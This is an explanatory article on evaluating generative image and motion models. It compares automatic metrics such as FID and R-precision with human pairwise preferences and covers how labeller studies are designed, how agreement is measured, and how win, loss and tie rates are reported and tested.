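# Evaluating generative models with human pairwise preferences when FID and other automatic metrics disagree with people

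## Three ways to score a generative model, and a case where they disagree

A generative model is a program that produces new images, videos or human movements after training on a large collection of real ones. Most current models start from a prompt, a short text such as "a person walks forward and then sits down". The process involves chance, so the same prompt gives a different output each time. Many movements fit the prompt above equally well, so there is no single correct output to compare against. Researchers instead calculate automatic scores from a set of outputs, or show people two outputs side by side and ask which is better. These two approaches sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders.

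Generative models can be scored on fidelity, diversity and prompt alignment. Fidelity is how good each output looks, such as whether a hand has five fingers or a walking figure's feet stay planted instead of sliding. Diversity is how varied the outputs are. A model that returns the same flawless portrait for every request has high fidelity and almost no diversity. Prompt alignment is how well an output matches its text prompt. Definitions vary slightly, and Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, define diversity more strictly, as how much of the real data's range the generated data covers.

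### What each method can register

The best-known automatic scores compare embeddings rather than raw pixels or joint positions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for each item, with similar items placed close together. The score uses the distances between embeddings, so its quality depends heavily on the network.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a distribution-level metric, meaning it scores a whole set of outputs. It compares the average and spread of the generated embeddings with those of real data, and a lower score means a closer match. For images, the embeddings come from a network called Inception; for motion, researchers substitute a motion network and keep the name. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) points out that poor fidelity and poor diversity can both raise FID, and the score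 does not distinguish between them. FID also cannot measure prompt alignment, because metrics of this type ignore the prompt, an objection raised in *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Pairing every output with the wrong prompt would not change a model's FID.

Retrieval scores measure how well outputs match their prompts. To compute R-precision, the prompt for a generated output is put in a list with unrelated texts, and the list is ranked by distance to the output in a shared embedding space. *MUGEN* (2026) reports that the list holds 32 texts for HumanML3D, the standard dataset of recorded motions with descriptions. "Top-1" is the share of outputs whose own prompt ranks first, and "top-3" is the share whose prompt ranks in the first three. R-precision doesn't measure diversity, so a model's score doesn't fall if it produces the same apt motion every time for a given prompt.

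In a human comparison, a labeller sees two outputs for one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The results are shares of wins, losses and ties. Labellers can weigh fidelity and alignment together, and they notice faults that nobody anticipated. They can't judge diversity well, because they usually see only one output from each model at a time.

### How to measure agreement between a metric and people

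A metric can agree with people about whole models or about single outputs. The definitions in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of text generation, carry over directly. Suppose several models each answer *n* prompts, and let *X* hold the human scores and *Y* the metric's scores. With *C* for a correlation, model-level agreement averages first and correlates afterwards, while sample-level agreement correlates within each prompt and then averages:

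$$r_{\text{model}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}), \qquad r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i)$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the scores of all the models on prompt *i*, and $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the models' averages over all prompts. Some researchers correlate the scores of all individual outputs together, without grouping them by prompt.

*C* can be any of several correlations, and *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares the common ones. Pearson's measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's takes the number of pairs the metric orders correctly, subtracts the number it orders wrongly, and divides by the total number of pairs. All three run from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1. *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark for human movement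 in generated video, includes a typical model-level check. It gives each model 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then uses Spearman's correlation to compare the resulting human ranking with the metric's.

Pairwise accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of human comparisons in which the metric gives the winner the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. *VISTAR* (2025), an image benchmark, follows a common convention and leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. Deutsch and colleagues argue for keeping ties and giving a metric credit when it predicts them. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's correlation.

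These measures can disagree completely. In the invented example below, five models answer two prompts, and people give each model the same mark on both prompts.

| Model | People, either prompt | Metric, prompt 1 | Metric, prompt 2 | Metric, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 38 | 34 |
| B | 4 | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 54 | 32 |
| D | 2 | 50 | 12 | 31 |
| E | 1 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

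The metric's averages rank the models in the same order as people do, so the model-level Spearman correlation is 1. But the metric does no better than chance on single outputs, because its errors there are large and cancel only in the averages. It ranks D first for prompt 1 and E second for prompt 2. Each prompt gives ten pairs of models, and the metric agrees with people on five of them for both prompts, a pairwise accuracy of 50%. The Spearman correlations within the prompts are 0.1 and −0.1, which average to zero.

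Conversely, a metric can order pairs of outputs correctly and still rank models wrongly. If a metric always ordered two outputs of the same model correctly but added a fixed bonus to everything model E produces, it would reach 100% pairwise accuracy on a dataset of same-model pairs and could still place E above A.

Real metrics show the same pattern as the table. *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (Voas, Huang and colleagues, 2023) collected human ratings of how natural 1,400 motions looked and how faithfully they followed their text. The motions came from four text-to-motion models and from real recordings. When scores were averaged by model, R-precision had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with faithfulness and 0.76 with naturalness. For single motions, both correlations were about 0.04, partly because R-precision scores a single motion only as a hit or a miss.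 The model-level correlations are based on just five averages, one for each model and one for the recordings, so chance could affect them.

### A study of generated motion from 2024

In *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether human preferences could improve MotionGPT, a model that treats movement as a language, and found along the way that metrics and people disagreed. They used preferences because recording human motion requires expert staff and a motion-capture system, while anyone can judge which of two animations better fits a sentence. MotionGPT has a fixed vocabulary of small units of motion, and a language model writes a sequence of those units in response to a prompt.

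MotionGPT's paired outputs were hard to tell apart on prompts from its own training data, so the team used GPT-3.5 to write new prompts in the same style. MotionGPT then generated two motions for each prompt, using different random seeds. Six computer science graduate students who already knew generative models labelled the pairs, because early trials had suggested that similar experience was crucial for high agreement. They picked the motion that better matched the prompt and recorded how much better it was. In a check of 50 samples, they agreed on 42 (84%).

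The dataset has 3,528 annotated pairs. The labellers rated one motion "much better" in 996 pairs, "better" in 607, "slightly better" in 497 and "negligibly better/unsure" in 116. They skipped the other 1,312, more than a third, typically because neither motion was reasonable. That left 2,216 pairs with a preference. The team set aside a random tenth of the whole dataset for testing.

Sheng and colleagues then tuned MotionGPT in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, a network that learns from the comparisons to score any motion for its prompt, and then adjusts the generator to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the motion the labeller chose and lowers that of the rejected one, without a reward model and with a penalty that keeps the generator near its original state. The automatic scores on the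 HumanML3D test set were as follows.

| Measure | MotionGPT | After RLHF | After DPO | Real motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-precision, top-1 (higher is better) | 0.405 | 0.415 | 0.426 | 0.494 |
| R-precision, top-3 (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
| FID (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.217 | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Variety per prompt (higher is more varied) | 3.495 | 3.196 | 2.523 | – |
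| Variety across prompts (closer to real is better) | 9.393 | 9.303 | 9.356 | 9.463 |

Both kinds of tuning had worsened the model's FID. In the human test, two graduate-student labellers with a high rate of agreement compared outputs from the DPO model and the original on 50 held-out prompts from the preference data, with ties allowed. The team repeated the comparison at several temperatures between 1.0 and 2.0 (higher temperatures make generation more random), and the DPO model won more often than the original at every one. Sheng and colleagues concluded that FID is "an inaccurate measure of the quality of the motion".

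### How much the disagreement proves

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation*, also criticise metrics like FID for reducing performance to a single score and often diverging from human judgement. The 2024 study is weak evidence for this, though, because it compares one tuned model with one original, and a single pair of models cannot yield a correlation. The labellers never compared the RLHF version with anything. With only two labellers and 50 prompts, each win rate also has a wide margin of error, though the repeated result across temperatures makes a fluke less likely.

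The votes and the automatic scores were based on different outputs. FID and R-precision were computed on the HumanML3D test set, while the labellers compared motions generated from prompts that GPT-3.5 had written. Tuning could have improved results on prompts like those in the preference data and made them slightly worse elsewhere, in which case the votes and FID would both be accurate. The preference data also rewarded the motion that best matched its text, which FID does not measure.

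R-precision can detect it, and the score rose from 0.405 to 0.426, in line with the labellers' votes. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless write that R-precision and FID both "correlate poorly with human evaluation". Their own results don't support this claim for R-precision. The results from Voas and colleagues give it some support, but only for single motions. Across models, that study found that R-precision correlated well with human evaluation, while FID correlated at −0.71 with faithfulness but only −0.27 with naturalness (lower FID is better, so a negative correlation indicates agreement).

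FID may also have picked up a real loss of variety. Variety per prompt, the average distance between motions generated from the same text, fell by 28% after DPO. Side-by-side votes cannot reveal this, because a labeller sees only one motion from each model and cannot tell whether a model would produce nearly the same motion again. Image models show the same narrowing. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that score well on preference rewards while their outputs converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that standard DPO progressively narrows the range of images a model produces.

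It is less clear whether lost variety explains the rise in FID. When Sheng and colleagues trained on smaller portions of their data, the runs with the least variety per prompt tended to have the worst FID, which supports the explanation. But RLHF reduced variety by only 9% and raised FID almost as much as DPO did. Variety across prompts, which should matter more to a score for the whole set, hardly changed under DPO. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports a separate experiment that also counts against the explanation. Over 800 steps of tuning a motion generator against a reward model, FID fluctuated between 0.11 and 0.18 for the first 600 steps and then jumped to about 0.5. Yet people judged the motions to be steadily improving, and variety per prompt ended higher than it began. FID may still have reflected a real problem, since the share of motions that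 a classifier recognised as the requested action dropped from 98% to 88%.

FID can also match human preferences when R-precision does not. In *DiMo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their model of the same name with MotionGPT-3 and real recordings. Top-1 R-precision put MotionGPT-3 first (0.553), DiMo second (0.528) and real human motion last (0.511). Raters who did not know the source of each animation reversed that order. Asked which motion fitted the text better, they chose the real one over MotionGPT-3 in 74% of comparisons and over DiMo in 60%. In a three-way test on 1,060 samples, they chose DiMo 39.6% of the time, MotionGPT-3 32.8% and the original MotionGPT 27.6%. FID matched the raters' preferences throughout. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network behind R-precision recognises motions more easily when they resemble its training data, so a model can score higher by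 imitating that data. They had an interest in the result, but it is hard to explain otherwise why real motion scored below three or four models on how well it matched its own caption.

They also list MotionGPT's FID on HumanML3D as 0.232, while Sheng and colleagues measured 0.178. This difference of 0.054 between two published figures for the same model is larger than the increase of 0.041, from 0.178 to 0.219, that preference tuning caused.

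Sheng and colleagues suggested training a reward model on human comparisons and using it as the metric, as image researchers had already tried. In their own attempt, the reward model's error on its training pairs fell to zero while its error on unseen pairs grew, a sign that it had memorised the examples. During RLHF, the generator then drifted towards motion units to which the original model assigned very low probability, and the rewards spiked. This is not surprising, since they had barely 2,000 usable training pairs. The reward model in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* learned from 46,740 pairs and picked the human favourite in 85% of unseen pairs, far more than any older metric in the same test. The paper still warns against using the same reward model both to tune a generator and to grade it.

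## How labeller comparisons are collected

A win rate depends on how researchers ran the comparison as well as on the models. A different mix of prompts, a reworded question or an extra answer option can change the win rate.

### Choosing prompts and generating outputs

Models have different strengths, so the mix of prompts affects the ranking. Arena, a public site where users vote between images from two anonymous models, publishes an overall ranking and separate ones for categories such as portraits and text rendering. In January 2026 Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. About 43% of Arena's prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic images, so models that do well on those have an advantage in the overall ranking. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a voting site that left out prompts involving Chinese text because most of the competing closed models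 could not render it reliably. This made the comparison fairer, but Qwen-Image's third place there is of little use to a designer choosing a model for Chinese posters.

Some prompts cannot produce useful votes. Arena removed about 15% of its image prompts, including requests for a text-only résumé or a video. Scores then rose for strong models and fell for weak ones, because votes on such prompts had made the models seem closer in quality than they were.

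Artificial Analysis writes its own prompts and spreads them evenly over use cases and capabilities, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Each month it retires prompts on which the higher-rated model's win rate is indistinguishable from chance. This makes differences between models easier to detect, but may also make them look larger than they would on ordinary prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends varied, open-ended prompts for realism and curated ones for ranking models on a limited budget.

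Researchers should also decide in advance how many outputs each model generates, and show them without selecting the best. If two models are equally good, but one team submits the best of four images and the other submits its only image, the first team wins 80% of the time, because each of the five images is equally likely to be the best. Artificial Analysis prevents this by generating one image per prompt, with each model's default settings and a seed of 42.

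A seed is a number that fixes the generator's random choices. Two versions of the same model often produce similar compositions from the same seed, so matching seeds makes it easier to see what tuning changed. *Draw and Tell* (2026) compared images this way, with three seeds per prompt so the result did not depend on one lucky seed. Unrelated models do not produce matching pictures from the same seed, but fixing the seed still prevents cherry-picking.

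Other inputs, such as audio, may need matching too. *Motion-Omni* (2026) compared a model that generates speech and gestures together with four rival systems. Two rivals animated Motion-Omni's own audio, so those votes reflected only the movement. The other two used a different speech model, so votes in those comparisons could have reflected the voice.

### Showing the pair and asking the question

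Labellers who know which model made an image may let the model's reputation influence their vote. Arena therefore reveals the names only after the vote, and its *FAQ* states that votes on named models do not count towards the rankings.

Some labellers also favour one side of the screen. Suppose labellers choose model A 70% of the time when they look at both images, but in a fifth of comparisons they click the left image without looking. If A always appears on the left, its measured win rate is 76%. If the software randomises the sides, it is 66%. Randomising removes the advantage of being on the left, but the careless clicks still pull the result towards 50%.

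The wording of the question determines which qualities labellers judge. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) asked professional designers which set of designs they would hand to the client. This question covers everything a client might care about, but the answers don't show which quality decided the vote. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) asked separately about text alignment, perceptual quality and aesthetic quality. For alignment, labellers received a checklist of what the image had to contain and were told to ignore style.

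Asking about each criterion separately can produce different rankings. *BAFIS* (2026) collected 1,377 votes on 459 pairs of images, with one vote per pair on each of bias, image quality and match to the prompt. Voters preferred FLUX.1-dev to DALL·E 3 specifically on image quality, a detail that a single overall vote would have hidden. Overall votes may also give too little weight to the prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, write that training on such votes captures broad appeal but largely misses whether an image includes every object the user requested.

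Even when labellers answer separate questions, they may rate an attractive output too highly for alignment. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023), a contest for models that generate gestures, measured how human the movement looked in one study and how well it suited the speech in others, which controlled for human-likeness. One way to control for human-likeness is to show labellers two movements from the same model, only one of them generated for the speech being played.

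Labellers can judge diversity directly if they see a grid of several images from each model instead of one, but a single striking or broken image may dominate a vote about quality. Labellers can also compare more than two models at once. *K-Sort Arena* (2025) shows outputs from four models, and a full ranking of them contains six pairwise results.

### Which answers labellers can give

In a forced choice, labellers must pick a winner. *Maestro* (2025) deliberately gave no tie option and told participants to choose at random if the images still seemed equal. Suppose labellers prefer model A in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer B in 20 and see no difference in the other 40. A forced choice gives a result of about 60 to 40, the same as if labellers had clearly preferred A in 60 pairs and B in 40. A tie option would record the 40 ties separately.

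People told to choose at random may still lean slightly towards one output, and a forced choice can reveal this. *Draw and Tell* had an AI model judge the same 1,200 pairs first with a tie option and then without one. The forced-choice results matched the earlier split among pairs not called ties, which suggests that the model leaned the same way on the pairs it had called ties. People may use a tie option differently, though.

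A tie can mean both outputs are good or both failed. The voting site in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) offers "tie good" and "tie bad" as separate answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a voting site for chatbots, received 1,291 valid votes, including 159 for a tie and 129 for "both are bad".

Labellers may also be unable to judge, for instance because they don't know the art style named in a prompt. *FigmaEval* (2026) records these comparisons separately and leaves them out of the total, since they contain no information about the models. A skip button can mix them with pairs in which both outputs are bad. In the motion study by Sheng and colleagues, a "both bad" button would have recorded most of the skipped pairs as joint failures.

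Some studies ask labellers how much better the winner is. A tool from NVIDIA offers five steps from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", along with "both bad" and skip. Graded answers contain more information, but labellers use the steps differently. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers compared interface designs on a four-step scale. One designer chose the middle steps 6% of the time and another 99.5%. On average, two designers agreed on the better design in 62.4% of pairs, but on the exact step in only 38.6%. Averaging these grades gives more weight to labellers who choose extreme answers.

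### Measuring agreement between labellers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same answer. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them to pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In this invented example, two labellers judge the same 100 pairs.

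| | Second labeller: A | Second labeller: B | Second labeller: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: A | 34 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| First labeller: B | 2 | 34 | 4 | 40 |
| First labeller: tie | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 34 + 34 + 12 = 80 of the 100 pairs, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69.

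Now suppose model A is much better than B. Each labeller chooses A 88 times, B 6 times and a tie 6 times, and they agree on 78 votes for A, one for B and one tie. Raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement is now 0.78 and kappa is only 0.08. The labellers agree that A is the better model, but their votes are almost no help in identifying the pairs where A doesn't win.

Kappa also depends on how researchers code the answers. If A appeared on the left in half of these pairs and researchers code the answers as "left", "right" and "tie", each labeller has about 47 lefts, 47 rights and 6 ties. Chance agreement drops to 0.45, and kappa rises to 0.64 for the same votes. Coding by side tests whether the labellers looked at the images at all, while coding by model tests whether they agree on individual pairs more often than they would if they knew only which model usually wins. A kappa is hard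 to interpret unless the paper states which coding it used.

Raw agreement, with no correction for chance, is even harder to interpret. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) asked labellers yes-or-no questions about images and reports that all raters gave the same answer for 80.3% of the images. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 89% of images would agree about as often. The reported figure also counts images with only one vote as full agreement.

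Krippendorff's alpha (α) compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing answers, so it suits crowd work, where each person judges only some of the pairs. It can also count some disagreements less than others. For the table above, alpha is 0.69, the same as kappa. If a tie against a preference counts as half a disagreement, alpha rises to 0.75.

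Reported agreement between labellers varies widely. The designers in *DesignPref* had a kappa and an alpha of 0.248 when choosing the better design. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) had five raters compare models side by side for diversity, and alpha exceeded 0.8 in every case. When alpha is low, a single vote is a poor guide to which output is better, but a win rate can still be useful because random errors partly cancel over many votes.

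### The 2023 survey and its proposed protocol

Early text-to-image papers often omitted details of how they collected human ratings. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers, mostly from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included any human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of samples, 11 the number of raters and 4 the number of ratings per sample. None reported agreement between labellers, and many used fewer than 100 samples per model.

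Otani and colleagues then tested several design choices on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers rated 100 real photographs and 100 images generated by Stable Diffusion on five-point scales. With standard labels, alpha was 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for alignment. More specific questions and labels, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies", raised these values to 0.39 and 0.26.

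Screening the workers made an even larger difference.

| Workers admitted | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Median seconds per task | Fidelity, Stable Diffusion | Fidelity, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a good record on the site | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Also located in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Also passed a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
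| Adults with the site's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The least screened group worked fastest and rated generated images almost as highly as photographs. Photographs scored 0.97 points higher than generated images in that group and 1.93 points higher among the Masters, so using only the least screened group would have cut the measured difference by about half.

The team also drew random subsets from ratings of 1,000 prompts to see how often the ranking of four models changed. They recommend more than 100 prompts in one passage and more than 500 samples in another. The number needed depends on how close the models are. In a separate test with 13 prompts and 60 ratings per image, small random samples of raters occasionally rated Stable Diffusion's images above real photographs on alignment.

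Otani and colleagues' protocol has labellers rate each image separately, instead of comparing pairs, for fidelity and alignment on five-point scales, with three ratings per image. They acknowledge that comparing is easier and more consistent. But a model can win a comparison because its rival is weak, and win rates against an outdated rival cannot be compared with newer results. Separate ratings avoid both problems if labellers in different years use the scale in the same way. The protocol also includes a template for reporting screening, pay, instructions and agreement between labellers. *SCOOTER* (2025) criticises the protocol for leaving out attention checks, which are questions with a known answer that catch inattentive workers.

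Two audits from 2026 found that reporting is still incomplete, at least in research on text generation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers on long-form text and found that 15% did not report the sample size and 23% did not report the number of annotators. 46% reported agreement figures, and none calculated in advance how many samples they needed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covered 2018 to 2025 and found that papers often did not report pay, training or agreement. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) reviewed 24 papers on gesture generation and concluded that their results were not directly comparable.

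### Careless votes and differences in taste

Labellers may disagree because some are careless or because their tastes differ. The screening experiment by Otani and colleagues suggests carelessness, since agreement rose when the fastest workers were excluded. The disagreement in *DesignPref* looks more like a difference in taste, because its labellers were trained designers and their agreement varied with the material, from 72% for forms to only 54% to 57% for login flows and media players.

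The usual remedies for carelessness are attention checks, minimum viewing times and several votes per pair. *RSI Arena* counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and dropped all votes from browsers that mostly failed this check. This and other filters left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Artificial Analysis blocks voting until the evaluator has spent a minimum time with each image. These rules do not depend on which model won. Removing people who often disagree with the majority is riskier, because it also removes people with unusual tastes.

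Majority voting can overstate how many people prefer an output. *Alchemist* (2025) had three trained assessors judge each pair and took the majority vote. If each assessor has a 70% chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A 78% of the time. This is an improvement if A really is better and the other 30% of votes are mistakes. But if 30% of people simply prefer B, the majority vote overstates A's support. In that case, it is better to report individual votes and recruit labellers who resemble the intended users.

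Researchers can look for patterns that show whether disagreement comes from opposed tastes within a group or from one unusual labeller. *TASTE* (2026) had groups of five designers compare AI-generated graphics and searched for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Opposed tastes within a group can produce more cycles than chance would, but *TASTE* found no such excess. In the group judging aesthetics, one designer belonged to the pair that disagreed most on every one of the five questions, which suggests a single unusual labeller. The paper recommends giving such a person's votes less weight or collecting a second round of votes, and advises against excluding the person.

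Asking the same person to rate the same images twice also helps show how consistent a labeller is. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one labeller re-rated a set of images after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was only 0.54. The paper attributes the inconsistencies to the labeller's growing sensitivity to errors of representation. Because one person's standards can change over time, low agreement between two people need not mean that either was careless.

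Some teams resolve disagreements through discussion or review. *KnowVis* (2026) reviewed the 12.8% of items on which ratings differed by more than one point. It correctly calculated its alpha of 0.72 from the original ratings, since agreement after review is partly a result of the review.

### Paid studies and open voting sites

The cost of a paid study depends on the labellers. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per task, which comes to about $750 before platform fees for the 15,000 ratings in their main experiment. Those ratings took 30 hours. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) spent about $15,000 on 15 experts, who tagged images and wrote questions about them, which takes much longer than voting. Some studies use unpaid volunteers from a narrower group. *Prism* (2026) recruited 200 volunteers through university mailing lists and campus announcements, and about three quarters were students.

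Open sites collect far more votes. Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for Arena, used about 5 million vote pairs, collected between April 2025 and June 2026, on more than 100 image models. They first removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. Open access also makes manipulation easier. Zhao, Rush and Goyal show in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that poor-quality votes can distort a ranking when they make up 10% of the total.

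Voters on Arena write their own prompts, so they know what they meant, while a hired labeller has to guess from the text. But when only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the result, researchers can't measure agreement between voters or tell a careless vote from an unusual preference. The prompts also depend on who visits the site, while a paid study can give every labeller the same pairs and deliberately include rare uses.

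When Artificial Analysis launched its image ranking in 2024, it relied on more than 45,000 preferences from an arena open to the public. It now counts only votes from private evaluators it has screened.

The choice of voters may affect individual votes more than the overall ranking of models. *Boogu-Image-0.1* compared scores from its own voting site with those on Arena's public leaderboard and found a Pearson correlation of 0.986 and an identical ranking. Its prompts covered photorealistic images, text rendering and stylised art, which are also major categories on Arena, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a different mix of prompts.

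## How to read win, loss and tie rates

Suppose labellers compare model A with model B on 100 prompts, with one vote per prompt. Model A wins 45 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 25. A paper could truthfully report this result as 45%, 60%, 57.5% or +15 points, depending on how it treats the ties.

### Four numbers from the same votes

Let *W*, *L* and *T* stand for the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

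| Measure | Formula | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | *W* / (*W* + *L* + *T*) | 45% |
| Win rate among decisive votes | *W* / (*W* + *L*) | 60% |
| Preference score | (*W* + *T*/2) / (*W* + *L* + *T*) | 57.5% |
| Wins minus losses | (*W* − *L*) / (*W* + *L* + *T*) | +15 points |

Ties lower the break-even win rate below 50%, which makes the raw win rate easy to misread. Model A won 45% of the comparisons and still beat model B, which won 30%. Because the other 25% were ties, the models would have broken even at 37.5% each.

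Wins minus losses is always twice the preference score's distance from 50%, so the two measures contain the same information. Model A's score of 57.5%, for example, corresponds to a lead of 15 points. As ties increase, the score moves towards 50% and the lead towards zero. The decisive win rate ignores ties, so it can make a rare preference look like a common one. *Vorch-Human* (2026), a study of generated videos of people, reports a comparison in which the rival model won 27.5% of judgements on visual quality, lost 18.3% and tied 54.2%. The rival won 60% of decisive votes, the same share as model A, but its lead was only 9.2 points.

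Raw win rates can also rank competing methods in the wrong order. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) tested StruPO, a program that rewrites prompts for image generators, against other prompt-rewriting methods. Fifteen labellers judged which image matched the original prompt better, and the majority decided the result for each of 2,000 prompts. The team later repeated the comparison without a tie option.

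| StruPO against | Wins / ties / losses | Raw win rate | Decisive win rate | Preference score | Forced-choice win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 721 / 738 / 541 | 36% | 57.1% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| VisualPrompter | 781 / 638 / 581 | 39% | 57.3% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 841 / 458 / 701 | 42% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

GPT-4o is the strongest of the three rivals by every measure except raw win rate, by which it looks the weakest. StruPO's raw win rate against GPT-4o is high only because that comparison had fewer ties.

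The last two columns nearly match because the tied prompts split almost evenly once labellers had to choose. The same happened when they judged aesthetics, where preference scores of 65.0%, 57.0% and 61.5% became forced-choice rates of 65.2%, 57.0% and 61.7%. In *Draw and Tell*, by contrast, the AI judge's forced choices matched its decisive votes. For human labellers, the preference score may predict forced choices better than decisive votes do, though this rests on one study.

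These measures don't have standard names. Video researchers often report a "Good–Same–Bad" (GSB) score. *RewardDance* (2025) and *SmartDirector* (2026) define it as wins minus losses, divided by the total number of votes, which gives model A 0.15. *Reg-DPO* (2025) uses the same name for (*W* + *T*) / (*L* + *T*), which gives 1.27. Equal wins and losses give a score of 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

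Medical researchers also have to choose how to treat ties when they compare pairs of patients. The win ratio, *W* / *L*, ignores ties, while the win odds count half of them as wins and half as losses. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* argues that ignoring ties exaggerates the benefit of a treatment. In a heart-valve trial it describes, with 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties, the win ratio was 1.48 and the win odds were 1.28. For generative models, the decisive rate fairly measures how often people choose a model's output when they have a preference. It exaggerates the model's advantage only if readers mistake it for a share of all comparisons. Readers can calculate any of these figures if a paper reports the number of wins, losses and ties.

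### Testing whether the lead could be chance

The sign test asks how often two equally good models would produce a lead this large. It drops the ties, which favour neither side, and treats each decisive vote as a coin flip. The chance of at least 45 heads in 75 flips is

$$P(X \ge 45) = \sum_{k=45}^{75} \binom{75}{k}\frac{1}{2^{75}} \approx 0.053$$

The two-sided test doubles this figure to 0.105, because model B could equally have been the one ahead. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so model A's lead is not statistically significant. A result of 47 to 28 would have been significant, with a p-value of 0.037.

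A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of win rates that fit the votes. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For a decisive win rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ votes, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For $\hat{p}$ = 0.6 and $n$ = 75, the interval runs from 49% to 70%. Model A could be slightly worse than B or win more than two thirds of decisive votes.

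Wins minus losses has its own interval, which keeps the ties. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses among $N$ comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{N}}$$

For model A this is 8.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +32 points. The preference score has half that margin of error, and its interval runs from 49% to 66%. All three intervals just include "no difference". How ties are counted changes the headline figure a lot but barely affects the strength of the evidence.

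One convention, described in the market research magazine Quirk's, distorts the test by splitting the "no preference" answers in proportion to the other votes. Model A would get 15 of the 25 ties and B would get 10, turning 45 to 30 into 60 to 40. The win rate is still 60%, but the Wilson interval is now calculated from 100 votes instead of 75 and starts just above 50%. The lead seems significant because 25 ties have been counted as decisive votes. Quirk's recommends a trinomial test, which treats "no preference" as a third outcome, and notes that dropping those answers gives almost the same result.

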